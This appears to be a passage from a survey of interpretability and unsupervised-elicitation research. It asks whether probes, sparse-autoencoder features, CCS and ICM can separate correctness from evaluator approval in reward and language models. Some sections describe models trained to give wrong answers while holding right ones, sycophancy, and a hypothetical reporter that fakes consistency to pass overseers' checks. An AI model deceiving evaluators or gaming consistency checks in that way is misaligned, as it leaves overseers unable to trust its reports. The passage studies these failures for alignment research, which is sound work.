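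Sparse autoencoders are meant to split such a feature into its separate meanings. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the resulting features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of several language models, they picked the 100 features whose activation differed most between worked reasoning and ordinary web text, the method earlier researchers had used to find "reasoning features". They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into web text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this noticeably activated between 45% and 90% of the features. These figures include small effects. The share with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66% in the main experiments.

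For the features that passed, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, looked for two types of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that barely did. None of the 248 features that Ma and colleagues examined qualified as a reasoning feature. Many turned out to respond to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test is severe, since Gemini had up to ten rounds, and even a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would probably fail. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a network spreads its reasoning over many features, none of which would count as a reasoning feature by itself.

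They suggest that sparsity encourages the mistake. Suppose every piece of reasoning contains the same cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 in one direction. The rest of the reasoning varies, and its squared strength, also 1 in total, is spread over 100 directions, so its strength in each is about 0.1. Training penalises activation to keep the number of active features low. If the penalty shrinks each activation by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue survives at 0.8, but about 95 of the other 100 activations disappear and the rest of the reasoning loses roughly 99% of its squared strength. Correct answers to different questions may have even less in common than pieces of reasoning, whereas a boxed final answer looks much the same every time. If so, an autoencoder is more likely to have a clear feature for the box than for correctness.

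### A patch that works for the wrong reason

So far the evidence for a name has been that the feature is active on the right examples, but researchers can also intervene on the network. In *activation patching*, they run a network on one input, replace part of its internal activity with the activity from another input, and see whether the output changes accordingly. If copying the activity along one direction makes the network behave as though it had received the other input, that direction seems to carry the relevant information.

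Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can go wrong in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their simplest example is a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and then back into $x$:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first hidden value has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect but is always 0, so it is called *dormant*. Only the third determines the output. When the network runs on 1, its hidden state is $(1,0,1)$. Replacing the third value with the one from a run on 5 changes the output to 5, as expected.

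Suppose we now patch along the direction halfway between the first two values. The two runs differ by $(4,0,4)$, and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is $(2,2,0)$. Adding it gives a hidden state of $(3,2,1)$ and an output of $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch succeeds perfectly, although the network never uses this direction to pass on its input, because the difference in the disconnected first value switches on the dormant second value.

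The researchers found a similar effect when GPT-2 Small, a language model, completed unfinished sentences. Each sentence introduces two people, names one of them again as the giver of some object, and stops just before the recipient's name. Patching one learned direction in a middle layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching all of that layer's activity slightly increased the preference, by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the patch's effect fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that kept most of its effect after the same removal (140.7% before, 127.5% after), and confirmed its role with other experiments.

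Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They apply the same test to the third hidden value in the small network, which everyone agrees the network uses to compute its output. Removing the part of that direction that can't affect the output reduces the patched result from 5 to 1.8, so a valid direction fails the test. They also note that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component often contributes to an answer without being able to change it alone. The objection to the test seems right, but the small network still shows that a successful patch can be misleading.

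More recent work focuses on how researchers find these directions. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) observe that copying one learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire state that contains it. On one benchmark, directions learned by a popular method typically had two to three times the effect of copying the whole state. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, copying the whole state changes the output from 1 to 5, but copying along roughly $(0.44, 0.55, 0.71)$ changes it to about 9.3. Training that keeps rewarding larger effects will tend to find directions like this one. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that training rewarded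 matching the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

They recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole state alongside that of any learned direction. This comparison would have flagged the 46.7% in GPT-2, since copying the whole layer had no such effect. It would not have caught the misleading patch in the small network, which has the same effect as copying everything. A larger effect than the whole state's doesn't prove that a direction is wrong either, since the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had one (140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole state). If a patch in a reward model changes the score as if a wrong answer had become right, that is a reason to investigate the direction further before naming it "correctness".

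### Names that hold up

Researchers have done better with properties they can vary on purpose. Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) wanted to stop reward models from favouring answers with headings, bullet points and bold type. They had a language model write 500 answers with this formatting and then remove only the formatting codes, which gave two versions of each answer with the same words. They ran both versions through a reward model and measured how much more active each feature was on the formatted one. A feature scored highly if this difference was large on average and varied little from pair to pair. They then set the ten highest-scoring features to zero, out of about 1.3 million in the first ten layers.

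They tried this on six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, using a benchmark that pairs correct answers with wrong ones. The intervention raised the models' average accuracy by 7.3 percentage points when the wrong answer had the better formatting and lowered it by 5.1 points when the correct answer did, as we would expect if the models had been relying on formatting. When the formatting was the same, accuracy fell by only 1.0 point. These results support the name "formatting", though the ten features clearly don't account for all of the bias. One model, Tulu, had preferred the correct answer only 33.9% of the time when the wrong one was better formatted. The intervention raised this to 44.2%, which is still below chance.

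The paired answers also showed that some names were bad. GPT-4o-mini had described one of these features as responding to "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", but it responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type. It had described another as being about data structures and functions in programming, but that one also responds to markers for emphasis. Someone who relied on these descriptions, which come from a procedure much like the one in SAFER, would have missed that both features respond to formatting.

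Even a well-named feature may not do the same job in every model. When Sun and colleagues took the formatting features they had found in one reward model and suppressed them in Tulu, its accuracy rose to 62.3% on pairs where the wrong answer looked better. But its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on pairs where the correct answer looked better, and its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu also uses these features to judge clarity and structure.

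Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use a simpler method, which they call *mechanistic reward shaping*. To correct a bias about length, for example, they collect correct answers in a concise and a verbose version. They average the reward model's last hidden state over each group and take the difference, which gives a direction $p$ of length 1. Before the model computes its score, they remove whatever part of the hidden state $h$ lies along that direction:

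$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

Removing a direction from a reward model needs no retraining and only about 500 labelled examples for most of the datasets used. One of the five reward models tested scored a correct answer above a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was verbose. Removing the length direction raised the second figure to 75.5% and left the first almost unchanged. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and removing a direction for expressed uncertainty nearly eliminated this penalty. With the length, position and uncertainty directions all removed, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The results for position bias, a preference for answers in a particular place in a list, were more mixed.

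The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. To find a direction for it, Fein and colleagues compared answers that agreed with a user's suggestion with answers that did not. In one reward model, on one set of questions, removing this direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0% where the model would otherwise have been right. But it also reduced agreement with *correct* suggestions, from 57.0% to 16.8%, where the model would otherwise have been wrong. "Agreement" would be a better name for this direction than "sycophancy", because the comparison did not test whether the agreement was unjustified.

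### Mistakes that more examples can correct

Better examples could correct the name of every misnamed feature described above. For the completeness features, researchers need finished solutions that are wrong. For the feature that responds to court cases, they need some legal answers, and for the sycophancy direction, they need to separate the users who were right from those who were wrong. In each case, two possible names lead to different predictions about an example, and a person can check which prediction is true. This is especially easy with formatting, because anyone can remove the asterisks from an answer without changing its content.

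To separate correctness from approval in the same way, researchers would need pairs of answers that evaluators approve of equally, where one is right and the other is wrong. When humans can check the answers, the only such pairs come from evaluators' mistakes that somebody has since caught. Increasing the number of checkable pairs from 500 to 50,000 would make the list of formatting features more reliable but would add no pairs of this kind. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their study covers tasks with verifiable answers, and that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure elsewhere.

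Removing a reward model's biases toward bold type, padding and a confident tone can make it harder to notice any remaining confusion between correctness and careful approval. A careful evaluator also tries to ignore these features, so removing their influence will improve scores on every test with known answers, whether the model tracks correctness or predicts a careful evaluator's approval.

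## Whether logical consistency can identify correctness without human labels

Every test so far has depended on labelled examples, and evaluators can reliably label only the claims they can check. Logic might offer a way to do without labels. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and this rule holds even for claims that nobody can check. Researchers could search without labels for a feature inside a network that obeys this rule.

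In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made the strongest case for this approach, arguing that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share. A feature for French text, for instance, lacks these properties because it responds the same way to a French sentence and its negation. Burns and colleagues, like most of the researchers below, studied ordinary language models, so their results apply to reward models only by analogy.

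### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from a list of yes-no questions. Each question becomes a *contrast pair*, the same question with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run the language model on both versions and record its activations. To remove the most obvious difference between the versions, the final word, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and do the same for "No".

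A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the statement is true. If $p^+$ is the number for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ the number for the "No" version, the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

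The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the confidence term also pushes one of the two numbers towards 0. Here are four possible results for the question about cats:

| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
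| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Burns and colleagues average $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ to get an answer. The average is 0.85 in the top row, which gives the answer that cats are mammals, and 0.15 in the bottom row, which gives the answer that they are not, but both rows have the same loss.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. CCS can also recover information that a model's output doesn't contain. In one test on Amazon reviews, Burns and colleagues arranged the prompt so that the model's output was of little use, and CCS was 93.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for the output.

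It is less clear that CCS's accuracy comes from the consistency rule. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which doesn't use the rule. They took the difference between the two activations in each pair and found the direction along which these differences vary most. This method reached 70.1% accuracy, only about a point below CCS. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs, whose two members are so alike that truth is one of the few things that can differ between them.

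### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Their Theorem 1 concerns any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$. Define a probe by

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

The consistency term is then $[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term is $\min\{h(q),\,1-h(q)\}^2$, which is also 0, because $h(q)$ is either 0 or 1. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is $h(q)$.

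The rule could be "the question has an even number of letters". "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so a probe using this rule assigns 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". The probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but its answer doesn't depend on whether cats are mammals.

Real probes give numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and Theorem 2 extends the result to them. Take any probe and any other way of sorting the questions into yes and no. Wherever the two disagree, replace both of the probe's outputs $p$ by $1-p$. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the sum 0.1 away from 1, as before. The loss does not change, provided that the confidence term treats outputs near 1 in the same way as outputs near 0. (The original term slightly favours low outputs, so Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrical version.)

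The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. For training to find the letter-counting probe, the network would need an internal direction for whether the answer "Yes" or "No" matches the number of letters, and there is little reason for it to have one. It is much more likely to have a direction for whether an answer matches somebody's opinion, since language models learn from text in which people agree and disagree.

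Farquhar and colleagues tested what unsupervised methods find by adding distractions to the prompts. In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, read film reviews, and the task was to classify each as positive or negative. The methods did well with ordinary prompts. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA sorted the prompts largely by the added word, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Some of these probes sorted the prompts by word with 100% accuracy.

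In a more realistic version, each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and gave her opinion of the review, which was also random. The unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict whether the review was positive. A probe trained on labels could still find the right answer, so the activations did contain it. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions was more resistant but showed the same pattern once the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

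The distraction in this experiment was meant to show how difficult it is to name a feature, and the distracting feature itself has no settled name. Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote against calling it "Alice's opinion". Each prompt uses "positive" or "negative" in two places, once as Alice's view and once as the proposed answer, so the feature might only track whether the two words are the same.

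A third experiment comes closest to the situation of a reward model. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, while accuracy on the other thirteen topics remained fairly high. PCA mostly gave the right answer on companies as well. If researchers could check only those thirteen topics, they could not tell which CCS probes would give Alice's answer about companies and which would give the correct one.

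### Which end is "true"

CCS divides statements into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is true, as the top and bottom rows of the table show. Burns and colleagues settled this by scoring the probe both ways on the test questions and keeping the higher accuracy, which requires labels. This method also means the reported accuracy can never be below 50%.

They suggest that, in principle, statements joined with "and" can show which of the probe's two groups is the false one. Suppose the probe puts two statements in opposite groups. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and whichever group contains it is the false one. The negation rule can't identify the false group because it still holds if we swap "true" and "false" everywhere, while the rule for "and" does not.

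Telling one end of the feature from the other is a minor problem compared with choosing the right feature, since a few reliable labels would be enough. But neither the labels nor the "and" test would show whose standard of truth the probe reflects. Someone who accepts one statement and rejects another will also reject the two joined by "and", so the test identifies the "accepted" end of a predicted-approval feature just as well as the "true" end of a truth feature.

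### Checking answers against each other

Consistency under negation is a very weak requirement. A stronger check could compare answers across many situations, as Christiano and colleagues consider for the SmartVault. The human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would believe, handles each scene separately. If tampering is obvious in one scene and invisible in a nearly identical one, the simulator will report tampering only in the first, and a person comparing the two reports might become suspicious.

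In their more precise example, some harmless-looking property of the AI's actions, such as repeated access to one location in memory, is the first step in corrupting the camera. When this property is present, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and a 1% probability to a genuine defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person notices the memory access but doesn't understand it, and thinks tampering and a successful defence each have a 1% chance.

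Whenever the diamond looks safe, this person considers the two explanations about equally likely and sees no reason to believe both. Over many such scenes, the human simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time, but both together less than 1% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of scenes. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a safe diamond 1% of the time, with both together in about 0.5% of scenes, as expected if the two were independent. Training could penalise the human simulator's suspicious pattern without anyone knowing whether the diamond was safe in any particular scene.

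This is better than relying on negation, because it exploits mistakes in the human's understanding of the world. But Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that would get around it. The reporter starts with the human simulator's answers, searches for combinations of properties that would produce suspicious correlations, and adjusts its answers until the correlations disappear.

To adjust its answers in the right direction, the reporter needs some information about where the human is wrong, but not all of the predictor's knowledge. Suppose the human's model of the world has $N$ variables, the predictor's has $10^{12}N$, and a model with $2N$ variables is good enough to find the relevant mistakes. Running the $2N$-variable model many times would still take far less computation than translating the predictor's knowledge honestly. Even a training method that favours reporters that use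 less computation could therefore produce one that only looks consistent.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy of this kind can pass any set of checks, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. But they call their argument "very far from watertight" and acknowledge that some check might make honesty easier than cheating.

The counterexample is less worrying for a reward model that has already been trained, because its features did not develop under pressure to pass the researchers' checks. If a feature is consistent in ways that nobody selected for, that is some evidence that it tracks correctness. But researchers reintroduce this pressure if they search thousands of directions for the one that best passes a check, as CCS does, and they should then expect to find one that passes.

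### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, obtained much better results than CCS with a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It doesn't look for a feature. It labels a set of examples "true" or "false" using the language model's own predictions, and then trains the model on those labels. For a set of labelled examples $D$, it tries to maximise

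$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

The first part, *mutual predictability* $\mathcal{P}(D)$, measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others by summing the labels' log probabilities. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. Two are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the other two are the reverse. Logic requires only that each claim and its reverse get opposite labels, so labelling lying and hacking as more harmless is just as consistent as labelling honesty and correct code that way. But the language model has learned how people use the word "harmless", which makes the usual labels more predictable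 to it. ICM can therefore identify which set of labels is "true" without being given any labels, unlike CCS.

The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally when it doesn't, which helps it escape bad starting points.

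On solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, ICM reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for CCS and 78.1% for training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9%, 63.0% and 92.0%. The comparison with CCS isn't quite fair, because ICM fine-tunes the model while CCS only reads its activations, but it is impressive that ICM nearly matched training on correct labels.

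One of the tests used a task that the evaluators couldn't judge reliably. Given two blog posts, the model had to pick the one by a male author. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers were known. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time, compared with 79.7% for ICM and 80.5% for training on correct labels. If ICM had followed ordinary evaluators' judgments, it should have scored close to 60%. This is good evidence that coherence can identify correct answers that evaluators miss when the model has learned the relevant concept well.

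On a third benchmark, Alpaca, the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and the majority vote of four people determined the "correct" choice. ICM agreed with the majority 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on labels from individual annotators. So the same method recovers the right answer in mathematics but majority approval on Alpaca. It finds whichever concept the prompt evokes, as long as the model has learned that concept.

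Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) fails when the concept being labelled isn't already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. They credit most of ICM's success elsewhere to mutual predictability and a smaller part to logical consistency. Without logical consistency, the search sometimes gives every example the same label, which happened almost every time on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA.

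Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with a reward model based on human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, where correctness is easiest to check. Another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants, so the scores measure predicted approval more directly than correctness. Wen and colleagues say that people would still need to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

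### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that these methods can work without supplied labels because the supervision is already present in the pretrained model. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set, and show that ICM maximises a closely related quantity.

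In one example, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to a person choosing mayonnaise for both burgers and chips, and 0.175 to mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips. For burgers alone, mustard ties with "something else" as the most likely choice, at 0.35 each. For chips alone, ketchup ties with "something else" at the same probability. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent combination, because people who like it on one tend to like it on the other. Coherence reflects which answers tend to go together in the training text, and answers can go together for reasons other than being true.

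Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for combining coherence with $N$ labelled questions. Let $b$ be the number of bits needed to describe the complete set of true answers using the model's probabilities, so that $b$ is small when the model finds the truth likely. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = 2b + \log_2 e.$$

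With 10,000 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula guarantees about 80% accuracy if the truth takes 100 bits to describe, but only about 65% if it takes 300. The guarantee weakens as the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the truth falls. The proof also assumes that the labelled questions are a random sample of all the questions. Questions the evaluator is unable to judge can't be in that sample, so the guarantee does not cover them.

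### When something else is more prominent

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that standard benchmarks overstate how well these methods work, because truth is usually the most prominent feature in those benchmarks. They took pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a cue to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. For *sycophancy*, they added a statement to the prompt that a professor agreed with that solution's answer. For *punctuation*, they added extra exclamation marks and question marks to the solution, and for *tense*, they put it in the past or future tense.

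The sycophancy cue, which indicated an authority's approval, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation cue and within 2 with the tense cue. The larger drop from the sycophancy cue is discouraging for attempts to separate correctness from approval.

The other tests used naturally occurring distractions. One set of political statements had independent labels for factual accuracy and for left- or right-wing leaning. A set of online comments had labels for toxicity and for sexual explicitness. Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could pick out malicious computer commands after training on examples that were almost all safe.

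Alongside CCS and PCA, they tested *bootstrapped prompting*, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They used this instead of ICM, which takes more compute. They also tested an *easy-to-hard* probe, trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and a *mixed* probe, trained with both those labels and the CCS loss. They also tried *ensembles*, which combine the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. Some ensembles weighted each member by its performance on the easy statements, and the others reversed the scores of any member that mostly disagreed with the rest.

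| Method | Prompt asks for factual accuracy | Prompt asks for sexual explicitness | AUC on malicious commands (99–100% safe training set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS or PCA probe | Follows political leaning | Follows toxicity at least as closely | 0.75 at most |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Follows political leaning | Follows explicitness more closely | 0.75 at most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Follows political leaning | Follows toxicity at least as closely | 0.87 (70B model), 0.67 (8B model) |
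| Mixed probe | Follows political leaning | Follows toxicity at least as closely | 0.75 at most |
| Ensemble of random probes | Follows political leaning | Follows toxicity at least as closely | 0.75 at most |
| Ensemble of principal components | Follows factual accuracy more closely | Follows toxicity at least as closely | 0.75 at most |

No method passes every test. The ensembles of principal components are the most interesting because they avoided political leaning, but they did not avoid toxicity. The easy-to-hard probe did best on the malicious commands, at least with the larger model, but it relies on labels rather than consistency.

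In a further test, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. Ideally, a method would give the opinions intermediate scores, but the methods were about as confident about politics as about arithmetic. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the same researchers' summary of the work, reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct. The method looks for answers that fit together, as the opinions in a political outlook do.

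Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had the labels. They warn that an inadequate method could fail unnoticed on questions beyond evaluators' ability to judge, where no one has labels. The risk may be greater in reward models than in the language models they tested, because approval is likely to be among a reward model's most prominent features.

### What consistency excludes

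A predicted-approval feature may fail a consistency test. Suppose there are 100 yes-no questions beyond the horizon, each with two persuasive essays, one for "yes" and one for "no". Evaluators read the essays one at a time. They approve of both essays on 20 questions, reject both on 10, and approve of exactly one on the remaining 70. A perfect predicted-approval feature would have an average CCS loss of 0.5, twice the loss from answering 0.5 every time. A perfect correctness feature would have a loss of 0. In this example, the consistency test distinguishes the two features without labels, which no number of checkable examples could do.

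The test cannot show whether the predicted-approval feature is correct on the other 70 questions. If evaluators chose the wrong essay on 35 of them, the feature would be wrong 35 times and still be perfectly consistent.

Some consistency tests are also too easy for reward models. For pairs of responses, Wen and colleagues use the rule that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probabilities of the two preferences always add to 1, because $\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_B - r_A) = 1$ for any scores. A reward model would therefore pass this test even if it scored responses only by their number of commas.

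A feature that fails a consistency test may still be about correctness, since a network may represent truth well in plain statements and badly in negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) sets out to test the hypothesis that this difference depends more on the language model than on the probe.

Consistency tests have the most difficulty with evaluators who are wrong but coherent. Farquhar and colleagues expect stronger consistency tests to have this problem too, because language models can represent the beliefs of many different people and groups, and those beliefs largely obey the same rules as knowledge. If a panel of mathematicians accepts a false lemma and the theorems they derive from it, and rejects the negations of those theorems, a feature that predicts the panel's verdicts would pass every test that the panel's own beliefs pass. Careful evaluators look for contradictions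 in their beliefs and remove them, which makes such a feature harder to detect.

A lemma that can be disproved contradicts the axioms, so a consistency test that covered every consequence would eventually find the contradiction. But the test would have to include the steps that lead to it, and once somebody can follow those steps, the lemma is one that humans can check.

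## Whether a feature that holds across subjects and difficulty levels can be trusted further

Researchers can also judge a feature by how it performs on questions they did not use to fit it. Suppose they find a direction that separates right from wrong answers to easy geography questions, and it also works for chemistry, contract law and much harder questions. They may then want to trust it on answers that nobody can check.

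The best argument for trusting such a feature on answers that annotators can't check begins with the simplicity of correctness as a concept. A network that deals with thousands of subjects could compute it once and use it in all of them. Approval seems to vary more by subject, because people want to see the working in mathematics and a reassuring tone in medicine. A feature that works in every subject is therefore more likely to represent correctness. The limit on what can be checked also comes from the annotators. The network's computation doesn't have to change when a proof becomes too long for them to follow, so a feature that has meant "correct" for every shorter proof should still mean it for longer ones.

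Researchers have tested several parts of this argument, nearly always on ordinary language models and not on reward models.

### Correct answers behind Bob's mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, to produce networks that have the right answer but give a wrong one. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 28 + 41 he rejects 69 and accepts 79.

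They then trained probes on Alice's prompts alone and applied them to Bob's. As they point out, Alice's prompts fit two descriptions of what a probe has found: the correct answer, or whatever the model is about to say. Bob's prompts separate the two. Their measure is the share of a gap that the probe recovers,

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}},$$

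where the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. (As before, guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.) The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap before rounding.

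In later layers, the probes sometimes switched to matching Bob's mistaken answers, so Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer where a probe does almost as well on Alice's questions as it does at any layer. The rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, but they arrived at it after seeing which layers' probes also worked on those prompts.

These results show that a network can keep a usable record of the right answer while giving a different one. But the researchers put the right answers there by fine-tuning every model on correct labels, and they restricted only the probe to easy questions. If questions were too hard for anyone to label correctly, the network would have to work out the answers itself and keep them separate from what people would say.

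The fine-tuning also made the correct answer identical to the answer Alice would give, because Alice is never wrong. It rewarded the network for representing Alice's answers, so a probe that still gives the correct answer when Bob appears may be detecting what Alice would say. In a reward model, the evaluators correspond to Alice, except that they make mistakes.

### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the subject by collecting true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They then trained a separate linear probe for each type on Llama-3.3-70B, a language model. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own type and also worked on the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitions had an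 AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

This is the strongest evidence for the economy argument, since statements about triangles and statements about Frodo have little in common apart from their truth. But the true statements are also alike in that an ordinary reader would accept nearly all of them, and would reject nearly all of the false ones. The instructions for generating the empirical statements asked for widely known, uncontroversial facts that were easy to verify.

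The probes did much worse on two further datasets. For *sycophantic lying*, Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular option. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's choice. For *expectation-inverted lying*, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUC of only about 0.55 on these datasets. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance.

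Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well in each domain as the best specialised probe. So there was a direction that worked across all the domains, though it was not found by training on a single domain. They conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist in the same network, which would explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether language models have a single representation of truth.

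#### What the geometry predicts

To explain why some probes transfer and others don't, they compare the probes' directions. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, their measure is the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

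Ordinary cosine similarity leaves out $\Sigma$ and weights every direction equally. Suppose each activation has two numbers that vary independently, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 0.01. The probes $w_A = (1,10)$ and $w_B = (1,-10)$ have an ordinary cosine of $(1-100)/101 \approx -0.98$, so they look like opposites. Including $\Sigma$ gives $(100-1)/(100+1) \approx 0.98$. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second number, which hardly varies, so they rank almost all examples in the same order.

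In the experiments, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Most of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama's activations barely vary, and their noise dominates the ordinary cosine.

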